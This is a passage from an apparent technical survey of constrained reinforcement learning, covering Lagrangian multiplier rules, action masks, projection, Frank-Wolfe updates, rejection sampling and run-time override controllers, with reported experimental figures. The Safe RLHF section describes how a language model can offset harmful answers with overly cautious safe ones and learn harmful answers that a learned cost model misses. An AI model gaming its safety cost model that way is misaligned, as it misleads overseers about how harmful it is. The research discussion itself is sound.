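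Zhang and colleagues define the average excess over violating episodes only, but their numbers fit an average over all episodes. If half of the CarButton episodes under ADRC exceeded the limit of 25 by 14.8 on average, the average cost could be at most about 33, but the paper reports 34.2. If the excess is instead averaged over all episodes, it is the strong violation per episode, and the average cost minus 25 is the weak violation per episode, both calculated from actual rather than expected costs.

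The weak violation can be negative while the strong violation is positive. With TRPO and ADRC on RacecarGoal, the average cost of 22.0 was below the limit, so the weak violation was negative and the run complied as judged by its cost rate. But 34 per cent of the episodes exceeded the limit, and the strong violation was 6.2 per episode.

#### Where the new rule gains little

On some tasks, none of the three rules kept violations low. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, 99 to 100 per cent of CarButton episodes exceeded the limit whichever rule set the multiplier. Even with PPO, ADRC's violation rate on the same task was 94 per cent in a further experiment, compared with 50 per cent in the main results. PID was not reliably better than the ordinary rule. With PPO on a task where the racecar pushes a box, its violation rate was 71 per cent, compared with 58 per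 cent for the ordinary rule.

ADRC also needs tuning, although it is meant to reduce that need. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate rose from 20 per cent at a proportional gain of 0.01 to 33 per cent at 0.1 and 70 per cent at 1. At the highest gain on CarPush, where the small car pushes a box, ADRC violated the limit in 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 67 per cent for PID and 46 per cent for the ordinary rule.

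To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. On RacecarGoal, removing either the moving target or the automatic adjustment raised the violation rate from 33 per cent, to 54 per cent in one case and 65 per cent in the other. Two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which part, so the test shows that both parts help but not which helps more.

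Fewer violations sometimes meant less reward. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed constraint, using TRPO with ADRC instead of PID reduced the violation rate from 39 to 1 per cent and the reward by a quarter. The average cost fell to 12, less than half the limit, so the agent was more conservative than the constraint required. In a swimming task, the same change reduced the violation rate from 35 to 11 per cent and increased the reward.

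Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the average violation over time. Their proof uses a simplified model of the learner in which the multiplier acts directly on the cost. They explicitly do not claim safety in individual episodes.

### A multiplier that could only rise

A faster multiplier cannot help if no policy meets the limit. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* simulates this case in a family house in Brussels, where an agent controls a heat pump. The agent must keep the temperature within a comfort range centred on 22.5 °C while using as little energy as possible. The range is narrower when the family is at home, and its width changes from one episode to the next.

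The cost is the number of degrees by which the temperature is outside the range, and the researchers set the limit on the expected total cost to zero. But an episode can start with the house already too cold or too warm, and the heat pump cannot cool. Every policy therefore has a positive expected cost, so the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-0)$$

can only increase the multiplier. In all ten training runs, five for each of two learning algorithms, it ended at the cap of 100 that the researchers had set. If they had chosen another cap, the agents would have learned under another penalty. The supposedly hard constraint therefore depended on a weight chosen by people, as a soft one does.

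The next table gives averages over three two-week test periods after training. A Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour. SAC and DDPG are the two learning algorithms, and the last row is for a planner that uses a model of the house.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (Kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, fixed weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
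| SAC, learned multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, fixed weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, fixed weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG, learned multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Planner, weight 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |

The learned multipliers increased energy use by about 30 per cent compared with a fixed weight of 2. With DDPG, this extra energy reduced violations by only 11 per cent. At low weights, a little extra heating prevents a lot of discomfort. Near the hard version, avoiding each further Kelvin-hour of discomfort took about a hundred times as much energy as at low weights.

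A fixed weight of 100 led to fewer violations than a multiplier that rose to 100. The way the researchers chose the training settings may explain this. For the learned multipliers, they looked for the settings with the lowest energy use among those that violated the range no more than a simple standard controller, which had 59.1 Kelvin-hours of violations on the test periods. Once a setting met this lenient limit, reducing violations further did not improve its chance of being chosen, whereas for the fixed weights every Kelvin-hour of violation affected the choice.

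According to the paper, a positive limit would let the multiplier settle at a finite value. It would also change the rule from "always stay in the range" to "do not leave the range by more than this much in total".

### Why agents exceed their limits

These experiments show five causes of violations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Many violations occur because training starts outside the limit. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the multiplier starts at 0.001, so the agent initially learns as if costs hardly mattered. A high starting value helps, but it reduces reward, as Achiam and colleagues observed. It does not help when the episode starts outside the limit, as in the cold house. The designers can then allow some time for recovery before they count violations, so that the cost includes only violations the agent could have prevented.

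Delay in the multiplier causes violations later in training too. The four-legged robot complied until it learned to run, because its multiplier was still suited to a robot that could only walk. A high starting value would not have prevented this if the multiplier had fallen by then. PID and ADRC address the delay directly, because they react to the current cost and its rate of change.

Noisy cost estimates can also push the multiplier the wrong way. Suppose the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40 and the agent averages over 20 episodes. The standard error is then about 9, so if a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit of 25, the estimate will often be as far off as 16 or 34. Halving the error requires four times as many episodes per update. Rules that adjust the multiplier faster are more exposed to this problem because they also react faster to random increases in the estimate.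 When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the swimming task, the violation rate of ADRC with TRPO stayed between 6 and 24 per cent, but the reward fell by about two thirds at the highest noise level.

If no policy can meet the limit, an ordinary multiplier climbs to its cap and stays there. Similarly, once no step within CPO's trust region reaches the limit, each update is chosen only to lower the cost, not to raise reward. A multiplier might also stay at its cap because the agent is learning too slowly, so designers can check whether the limit is attainable by training an agent to minimise cost alone. If its cost is still above the limit, they have to change the limit or the task.

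The last cause is that the limit applies to an average, while the rule applies to every episode or step. When Zhang and colleagues trained the racecar to drive in circles with DDPG and the ordinary multiplier, the average cost was 25.03, almost exactly the limit of 25, and 51 per cent of the episodes exceeded that limit. The multiplier worked roughly as intended, because an agent whose average is at the limit can be above it about half the time. A lower limit would make violations rarer, but to rule them out, the designers would need to control individual actions, for instance by overriding unsafe ones.

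### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

The same problem with averages arises with language models. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

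Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators judge the two qualities separately, and the developers train a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, and a limit of zero, the problem is

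$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[C(x,y)\big]\le0$$

A learned multiplier enforces the limit, so harmlessness gets more weight in the next updates when the average cost is positive.

The expectation covers all prompts, and safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. With the earlier machine, costs offset each other between episodes with different policies. Here they can offset each other between prompts under a single policy. The table illustrates this with three made-up sets of 100 answers, and its last column counts every safe answer as zero.

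| Costs of the answers | Average cost | Average of $\max(0,C)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90 at −2, 10 at +10 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 90 at −1, 10 at +10 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 at −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The first set is the safest by average cost, although it contains ten harmful answers and the third contains none. The second set exceeds the limit, but the model could meet it by making its safe answers even more cautious, without changing any harmful ones. Lowering the cost of a safe answer from −2 to −3 reduces the average as much as lowering the cost of a harmful one from 10 to 9. If caution makes answers less useful, the model becomes less helpful on harmless prompts and stays harmful on others.

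Peng and colleagues (2024) address this with Rectified Policy Optimization, which applies the safety requirement to every prompt and penalises each prompt that violates it. Safe prompts don't offset the penalty, as in the last column of the table, so the model can reduce it only by improving its answers to the others. However, if a prompt's cost is an average over several answers, a safe answer can still offset a harmful one to the same prompt.

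The stricter requirement also makes the multiplier harder to control. The average of $\max(0,C)$ is never negative, so with a limit of zero and the ordinary update, the multiplier can never fall, and it keeps rising as long as any violation remains. Even a single prompt that the model cannot learn to answer safely would drive the multiplier to its cap. A small positive limit would prevent this, but it would also permit some violations.

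Under the 2026 method for safe exploration with human feedback, described earlier, every policy used during training could meet a limit on average harm across prompts and still give harmful answers to some of them. Safer answers to other prompts would offset the harm in the average.

#### When the cost model is wrong

All these constraints apply to harm as predicted by a learned cost model, which can be wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful before training and that the cost model misses 5 per cent of them. If training removes every harmful answer that the cost model recognises and changes nothing else, the measured violation rate is zero, but ten harmful answers remain.

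Training can also make the missed answers more common. The language model learns to produce answers with a high reward and a low predicted cost, including harmful ones that users find helpful and the cost model scores as safe. A higher multiplier does not discourage these answers, since their predicted cost is low. To find them, developers need judgements from a source other than the cost model, preferably on answers from the newly trained language model.

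Ray and colleagues discuss a general form of this objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over to new tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a cost for hitting people applies in any factory. This is an argument for learning the two separately, since a good cost model could then be reused on many tasks, though a bad one would carry its mistakes into every task that reused it.

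## Enforcing rules outside the learned policy

A penalty or a multiplier changes what the agent learns to prefer, but the agent can still choose a forbidden action. Designers can instead block forbidden actions with a check between the policy and the environment. The rule can then hold from the first step of training.

### Removing actions from the list

If the agent chooses from a finite list, designers can use a mask $m(a,s)$, which is 1 if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 if it is forbidden. The softmax then covers only the allowed actions:

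$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m(a,s)\,e^{\psi(s,a)}}{\sum_b m(b,s)\,e^{\psi(s,b)}}$$

Programmers usually get the same result by replacing a forbidden action's score with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, so its computed probability is zero.

Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that policy gradients still work even though the mask comes from outside the policy. In each state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy $\pi'$ is an ordinary policy with its own gradient, and training improves $\pi'$ instead of the unmasked policy $\pi$.

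In one example, four actions have equal scores and the agent receives a return of 1 after taking the first. Without a mask, the gradient for the four scores is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask forbids the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third. The gradient is then 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the update doesn't change the forbidden action's score.

The proof holds only if the update also uses the masked probabilities. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes a "naive" implementation that applies the mask when picking actions but not when updating the scores, so the gradient is computed for a different policy from the one used to pick actions.

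Huang and Ontañón tested masks and penalties in a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. On the largest map, the agent has to select a unit from 576 squares, of which usually only two contain a unit it can command. The masked agent scored 40 on all four map sizes. Agents penalised for invalid actions reached 40 only on the smallest map, with a penalty of 0.01, and never scored above 1 on the larger maps. With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the agent learned to avoid invalid units but harvested nothing. Naive masking also worked, but on the largest map it took 49 per cent of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for correct masking.

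Masks can also be used to give a learner advice based on human knowledge, as in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025).

### Projection and the zero gradient

A robot's motor torque can take any value in a range, so designers cannot list the forbidden actions. They describe the allowed actions in state $s$ as a set $C(s)$. A projection then replaces the network's output $z$ with the nearest point in that set.

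Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, explain how this can stop the agent from learning. Suppose the action is a single number that must not be negative, and the best action is 1. The projection turns the network's output $z$ into the action $\max(0,z)$, so an output of −2 becomes the action 0. Training calculates how the reward would change if $z$ changed slightly, but at $z=-1.9$ the action is still 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and the network learns nothing from this state however often the agent visits it.

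The problem is worst early in training, when the outputs are often far outside the allowed set. When the output has several dimensions, projection onto a smooth boundary removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, but projection onto a corner can remove the whole gradient.

Designers can leave the projection out of the gradient calculation, but the learner then uses its estimate of the action value $Q$ at the original output $z$. Because the agent has only taken projected actions, the learner has no data on what happens at $z$, and its estimated gradient there can be wrong.

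### Frank-Wolfe from a feasible start

Lin and colleagues' method, Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation (FWPO), keeps every action inside the allowed set. In its basic form it stores one action $a_k(s)$ for each state, and all of these actions must be allowed at the start. At each iteration $k$ it evaluates the current policy and then updates every state:

$$c_k(s)=\arg\max_{c\in C(s)}\big\langle c,\nabla_aQ(s,a_k(s))\big\rangle$$

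$$a_{k+1}(s)=a_k(s)+\alpha_k(s)\,\big(c_k(s)-a_k(s)\big)$$

Here $c_k(s)$ is the allowed action that looks best according to the current gradient, and $\alpha_k(s)$ is a step size between 0 and 1. This is the conditional gradient method described earlier, applied to each state separately. Because the first action is allowed and the set of allowed actions is convex, all later actions are allowed. The pandemic study's guideline program lacks this guarantee because its scores may not start on target.

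One of the paper's tests distributes 90 bikes among three stations that hold at most 35 each. Suppose each station has 30 and the gradient is 3, 1 and −1. An ordinary gradient step of size 1 would give 33, 31 and 29, which adds up to 93. FWPO first finds the best allocation for this gradient, which fills the first two stations and leaves 20 bikes for the third. It then moves toward that allocation with a step size of 0.2, which gives 31, 31 and 28. The total is still 90, and no station is over its limit.

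Lin and colleagues prove that no iteration makes the policy worse in any state. They measure the remaining room for improvement with the gap $g_k(s)=\langle c_k(s)-a_k(s),\nabla_aQ\rangle$, the gain the gradient predicts from moving $a_k(s)$ all the way to $c_k(s)$. Combined over all states, the smallest gap in the first $T$ iterations shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, so reducing this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many iterations. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are smooth and that action values are exact. The policy approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

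#### The neural version

Because a neural network shares its weights across states, an update for one state can push its outputs in others out of the allowed set. The neural version, NFWPO, therefore adds a projection and a regression step:

1. Project the network's output onto the allowed set.
2. Take a Frank-Wolfe step from the projected action to get a reference action.
3. Change the weights by one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between the network's output and the reference action.

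In the earlier example, the network's output was −2. The method needs a bounded set, so this time the allowed actions run from 0 to 2. Projecting −2 onto this range gives 0. If a larger action looks better, the Frank-Wolfe step moves from 0 towards 2, and a step size of 0.1 gives a reference action of 0.2. The squared distance $(z-0.2)^2$ has a gradient of −4.4 at $z=-2$, so gradient descent now increases the network's output.

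The agent still needs the projection when it acts, because the regression brings the network's output closer to the reference action but doesn't guarantee that the output is allowed. In the neural version, the projection therefore ensures compliance, and the Frank-Wolfe step helps the network learn.

The table gives returns at the end of training, averaged over five random seeds. All the methods build on the learning algorithm DDPG and took only allowed actions. Higher returns are better, even when negative.

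| Method | Bikes, five stations | Data network | Robot arm | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFWPO | −15,132 | 13,771 | −4.8 | 6,513 |
| Projection outside the gradient | −16,123 | 1,514 | −11.2 | 2,747 |
| The same with a penalty for corrections | −16,123 | 9,010 | −8.7 | 3,065 |
| Projection inside the gradient | −16,686 | 1,668 | −7.3 | 1,399 |

In the bike task, the agent with projection inside the gradient made almost no progress, and most of its gradients were close to zero. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run within a limit on its total power. The NFWPO network largely learned to stay within this limit without projection. Its output before projection broke the limit on 3 per cent of steps, compared with more than 75 per cent for three standard algorithms that relied on projection.

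### Sampling until an action is allowed

Projection and Frank-Wolfe steps both require solving an optimisation problem, often a quadratic program, which takes time. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) introduces ARAM, which mostly avoids this by drawing an action from the policy, checking whether it is allowed and drawing again if it is not. Like a mask, this restricts the original policy to the allowed actions and rescales it, but the actions can be continuous and the allowed set need not be convex.

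The agent needs two draws on average to get an allowed action if half of the policy's actions are allowed, and 1,000 if only one in 1,000 is. An untrained policy may almost never propose an allowed action, so ARAM also trains the policy to propose them. The learner treats each rejected action as a step that leaves the state unchanged and brings a penalty.

Hung and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the original problem remains optimal when rejected actions are penalized. Rewards in their model are never negative, and a rejected action earns nothing, incurs a penalty and delays later rewards, so proposing one cannot improve on the best allowed policy. The result holds for any positive penalty, though a poorly chosen one can slow learning or make the agent too cautious. ARAM therefore trains one network on many weightings of reward and penalty.

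The next table compares ARAM with NFWPO. The valid-action rate is the share of actions that are allowed before any correction, and the times are for a million actions. Hopper and HopperVel are two versions of a task with a one-legged robot.

| Task | Valid, NFWPO | Valid, ARAM | Time, NFWPO | Time, ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 98% | 67 s | 45 s |
| HalfCheetah | 97% | 78% | 180 s | 57 s |
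| Hopper | 99% | 99% | 89 s | 62 s |
| HopperVel | 94% | 80% | 83 s | 64 s |

ARAM's main advantage is speed. NFWPO had the higher valid-action rate on four of the paper's eight tasks, and ARAM on three. ARAM's rate on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across seeds. In the tests, a projection corrected any remaining forbidden actions for every method, so these rates show how well the policies had learned the rule, not how often the executed actions broke it.

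### Overriding a controller

In control engineering, run-time assurance monitors the actions a controller proposes and changes those that would make the system unsafe. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares two types of intervention. One makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe, and the other hands control to a backup controller.

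They trained 880 agents because they distrusted earlier comparisons. When they tried to replicate published studies under equal conditions, almost all the claimed benefits of the safe methods disappeared. In their own experiments, the backup controller worked best for learning when the designers had defined the safe states in advance. Krasowski and colleagues also found in their benchmarks that replacing an unsafe action worked better than projection or masking.

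In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared an override directly with a learned multiplier. Their agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a small quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. At each decision, the agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it before observing the system again. Longer intervals reduce communication and computing but leave more time for something to go wrong.

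Before each action takes effect, a simple model predicts the tilt at the end of the interval. If the predicted tilt exceeds a limit, a standard feedback controller replaces the action and uses the shortest interval. The multiplier method uses the same prediction but only subtracts a penalty from the reward. A hard violation is a step on which the actual tilt exceeds the limit. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the agent with the highest average reward per step.

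| Task | Method | Hard violations, best checkpoint | Hard violations, end of training | Average interval, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Multiplier | 8% | 43% | 0.30 s |
| Pendulum | Override | 0% | 0% | 0.39 s |
| Cart-pole | Multiplier | 0% | 0.3% | 0.15 s |
| Cart-pole | Override | 0% | 0% | 0.31 s |
| Quadrotor | Multiplier | 35% | 59% | 0.19 s |
| Quadrotor | Override | 0% | 0% | 0.28 s |

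Haroon and colleagues found the override more efficient than the multiplier method, which produced intervals 21 to 52 per cent shorter at the best checkpoint. They explain that an agent with only a penalty has to choose intervals cautiously, while the override lets it choose long ones. When they trained agents without the override or its penalty, the average interval was also shorter, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

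The override reduces efficiency whenever it intervenes, because it switches to the shortest interval. At the end of training, it intervened on about 12 per cent of steps in the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, and the average interval in both was about half as long as at the best checkpoint.

The comparison covers three seeds and one set of multiplier settings. On the pendulum, the multiplier's final violation rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the average of 43 per cent is a poor guide to any single run. The researchers used another learning algorithm for a harder task with a quadrotor in three dimensions. Neither method had any hard violations there, and the multiplier's intervals were slightly longer.

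### What the guarantee assumes

Masks, projections and overrides all rest on the same argument, which has four premises:

1. The designers can check the rule before the agent acts.
2. The model behind the check is right.
3. At least one permitted action always exists.
4. The rule covers what matters.

If the first three assumptions are true, every action complies from the first step, however poor the policy is. Concluding that compliance prevents the harm also requires the fourth, and any of the four can be false.

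#### A rule that nobody can check in time

Suppose a city wants to close every shop that an infected person has visited today, but it has too few tests to identify everyone who is infected. An action mask can use only the positive tests, so the agent may pass every check and still leave such a shop open.

Limits on expected totals cannot be checked one action at a time either. Designers could replace the earlier limit of one expected closure per week with a count, masking "close" for the rest of the week after the first closure. The agent can check this rule before each action, but the rule is stricter because it never allows two closures in the same week, even if there were none in the previous month.

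#### A model that is wrong

The override in the pendulum task predicts the tilt from its current value, speed and acceleration. Suppose the tilt is 5° and growing by 10° per second, and the model predicts no acceleration. Over an interval of 0.3 seconds, the predicted tilt is 8°, below the limit of 8.6°, so the override allows the action. If the tilt in fact accelerates at 20° per second squared, it reaches 8.9° and breaks the limit. The error grows with the square of the interval, so at 0.05 seconds it would be 0.025°.

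Haroon and colleagues prove that, in a linear model of the system, the backup controller does not increase a weighted measure of all the deviations combined. The tilt alone can still grow briefly, and the real system is not linear. Their claim of zero violations therefore also depends on experiments, although they describe it as true by construction.

In those experiments, the override worked well even when its model was wrong. When the researchers reduced the mass in the cart-pole task by 30 per cent without updating the controller's model, every episode still ran to the end. The override intervened on 14 per cent of steps, and the average interval fell by 37 per cent. AlwaysSafe also needs an accurate safety model, but its limit applies to an average.

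#### No permitted action left

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet. A check that looks only one step ahead would intervene too late.

Hamilton and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from a smaller, control-invariant set of states from which the system can stay safe. Their formal definition of the smaller set requires only that some action leads to a next state that satisfies the rule. For the guarantee to continue, the next state must also be in the smaller set, and their formula for the backup controller checks this. For the car, the smaller set consists of the states where the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance.

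The backup controller must also work when it takes over. In the three-dimensional quadrotor task, even the shortest interval, 0.04 seconds, was slightly too long for it. In the linear model, some deviations would grow by 19 per cent per step under its control. The trained policy never triggered the override in the tests, so its success does not show what the backup would have done.

As with the knowledge graph, conflicting rules can forbid every action. Hung and colleagues assume the allowed set is never empty. If it were empty, ARAM could keep drawing actions forever.

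#### A rule that misses the harm

In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) trained one agent for each department of a simulated hospital. The agents control admissions and can speed up discharges. A mask removes patient transfers that violate triage guidelines or have no precedent in hospital records.

In the paper's test without the mask, premature discharges from intensive care were slightly rarer, at 0.190 per cent compared with 0.211 per cent with the mask. This result doesn't support the paper's claim that the mask preserves clinical safety, though the mask may well prevent other dangerous transfers. Without the mask, the total delay rose from 2,835 to 3,109 hours, a small increase compared with the standard deviations of 972 and 677 hours.

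### Preferences among the permitted actions

Once a mask or an override enforces the hard rules, the reward can handle the rest. The hospital agents can speed up discharges by 0, 5, 10 or 15 per cent. Because the list ends at 15 per cent, no reward can make an agent go further. Within this range, a penalty represents the risk of discharging patients too early:

$$1.5\,(e^{2\alpha}-1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed-up. At the full 15 per cent, the penalty is about 0.52, and the cost of extra staff for a ward with 20 beds adds 0.6, for a total of about 1.12. Each waiting patient reduces the reward by 1. Ignoring the other parts of the reward, the full speed-up is therefore worthwhile only if it shortens the queue by at least two patients.

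A penalty can also reduce the need for corrections. Ding and colleagues use one in their method for hard constraints on each action, both equations and limits. Suppose two generators must together produce exactly 100 megawatts, and the second can produce at most 30. If the network chooses 60 for the first, the equation gives 40 for the second, which is too much. A correction then shifts output from the second to the first, keeping the total at 100, until they produce 70 and 30. A modified Lagrangian penalty trains the network to make initial choices that need less correction.

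Learned multipliers can be combined with an action mask, because a masked policy still has a valid policy gradient. The pandemic agent could use a mask that leaves only "close" when hospitals are full, and a multiplier that limits closures at other times. But the limit should not count the forced closures. Otherwise a long outbreak may make the limit impossible to meet, and the multiplier would rise to its cap, as it did in the cold house, and make the agent avoid useful closures when it does have a choice.

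### What the agent may fail to learn

An agent that is prevented from breaking a rule during training may never learn to follow it. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask that had blocked invalid actions during training, the agent's score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. On the largest map, it selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

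*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that an allowed action gets a lower score when it turns out badly, while a forbidden action keeps its score, as "close" did under the earlier ban. Once the mask is removed, the agent may therefore prefer the forbidden action to an allowed one that turned out badly. In a neural network, updates for other actions and states can also change the forbidden action's score, but these changes are unrelated to the rule.

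An override can mislead the agent more directly. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate towards a wall, and the backup controller brakes. If the learning algorithm records the good result under "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating there is safe. Designers can record the corrected action instead, or penalise the agent each time the override intervenes. Haroon and colleagues subtract 100 from the reward for every intervention. Hamilton and colleagues tested several such designs and concluded that training with an override always risks making the agent dependent on it.

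An agent can record zero violations and still depend on the override. In one of Haroon and colleagues' tests, the pendulum agent had to use a fixed interval of 0.4 seconds and learned only the control input. The override intervened on 81 per cent of steps. Each intervention lasted only 0.05 seconds, so the backup controller was in charge for about a third of the time.

The learning algorithm also matters, but the evidence conflicts. Hamilton and colleagues found that an override helped PPO, which learns only from its latest experience, more than it helped an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Haroon and colleagues found that PPO, on a pendulum task, either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the override. They suggest that algorithms that reuse stored experience learn better from large but rare penalties.

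Designers can measure how much an agent depends on the override by testing the agent in a simulator with and without it, as Hamilton and colleagues did. If the agent fails without the override, they can still deploy the two together, but they should test the backup controller as thoroughly as if it ran the system alone.
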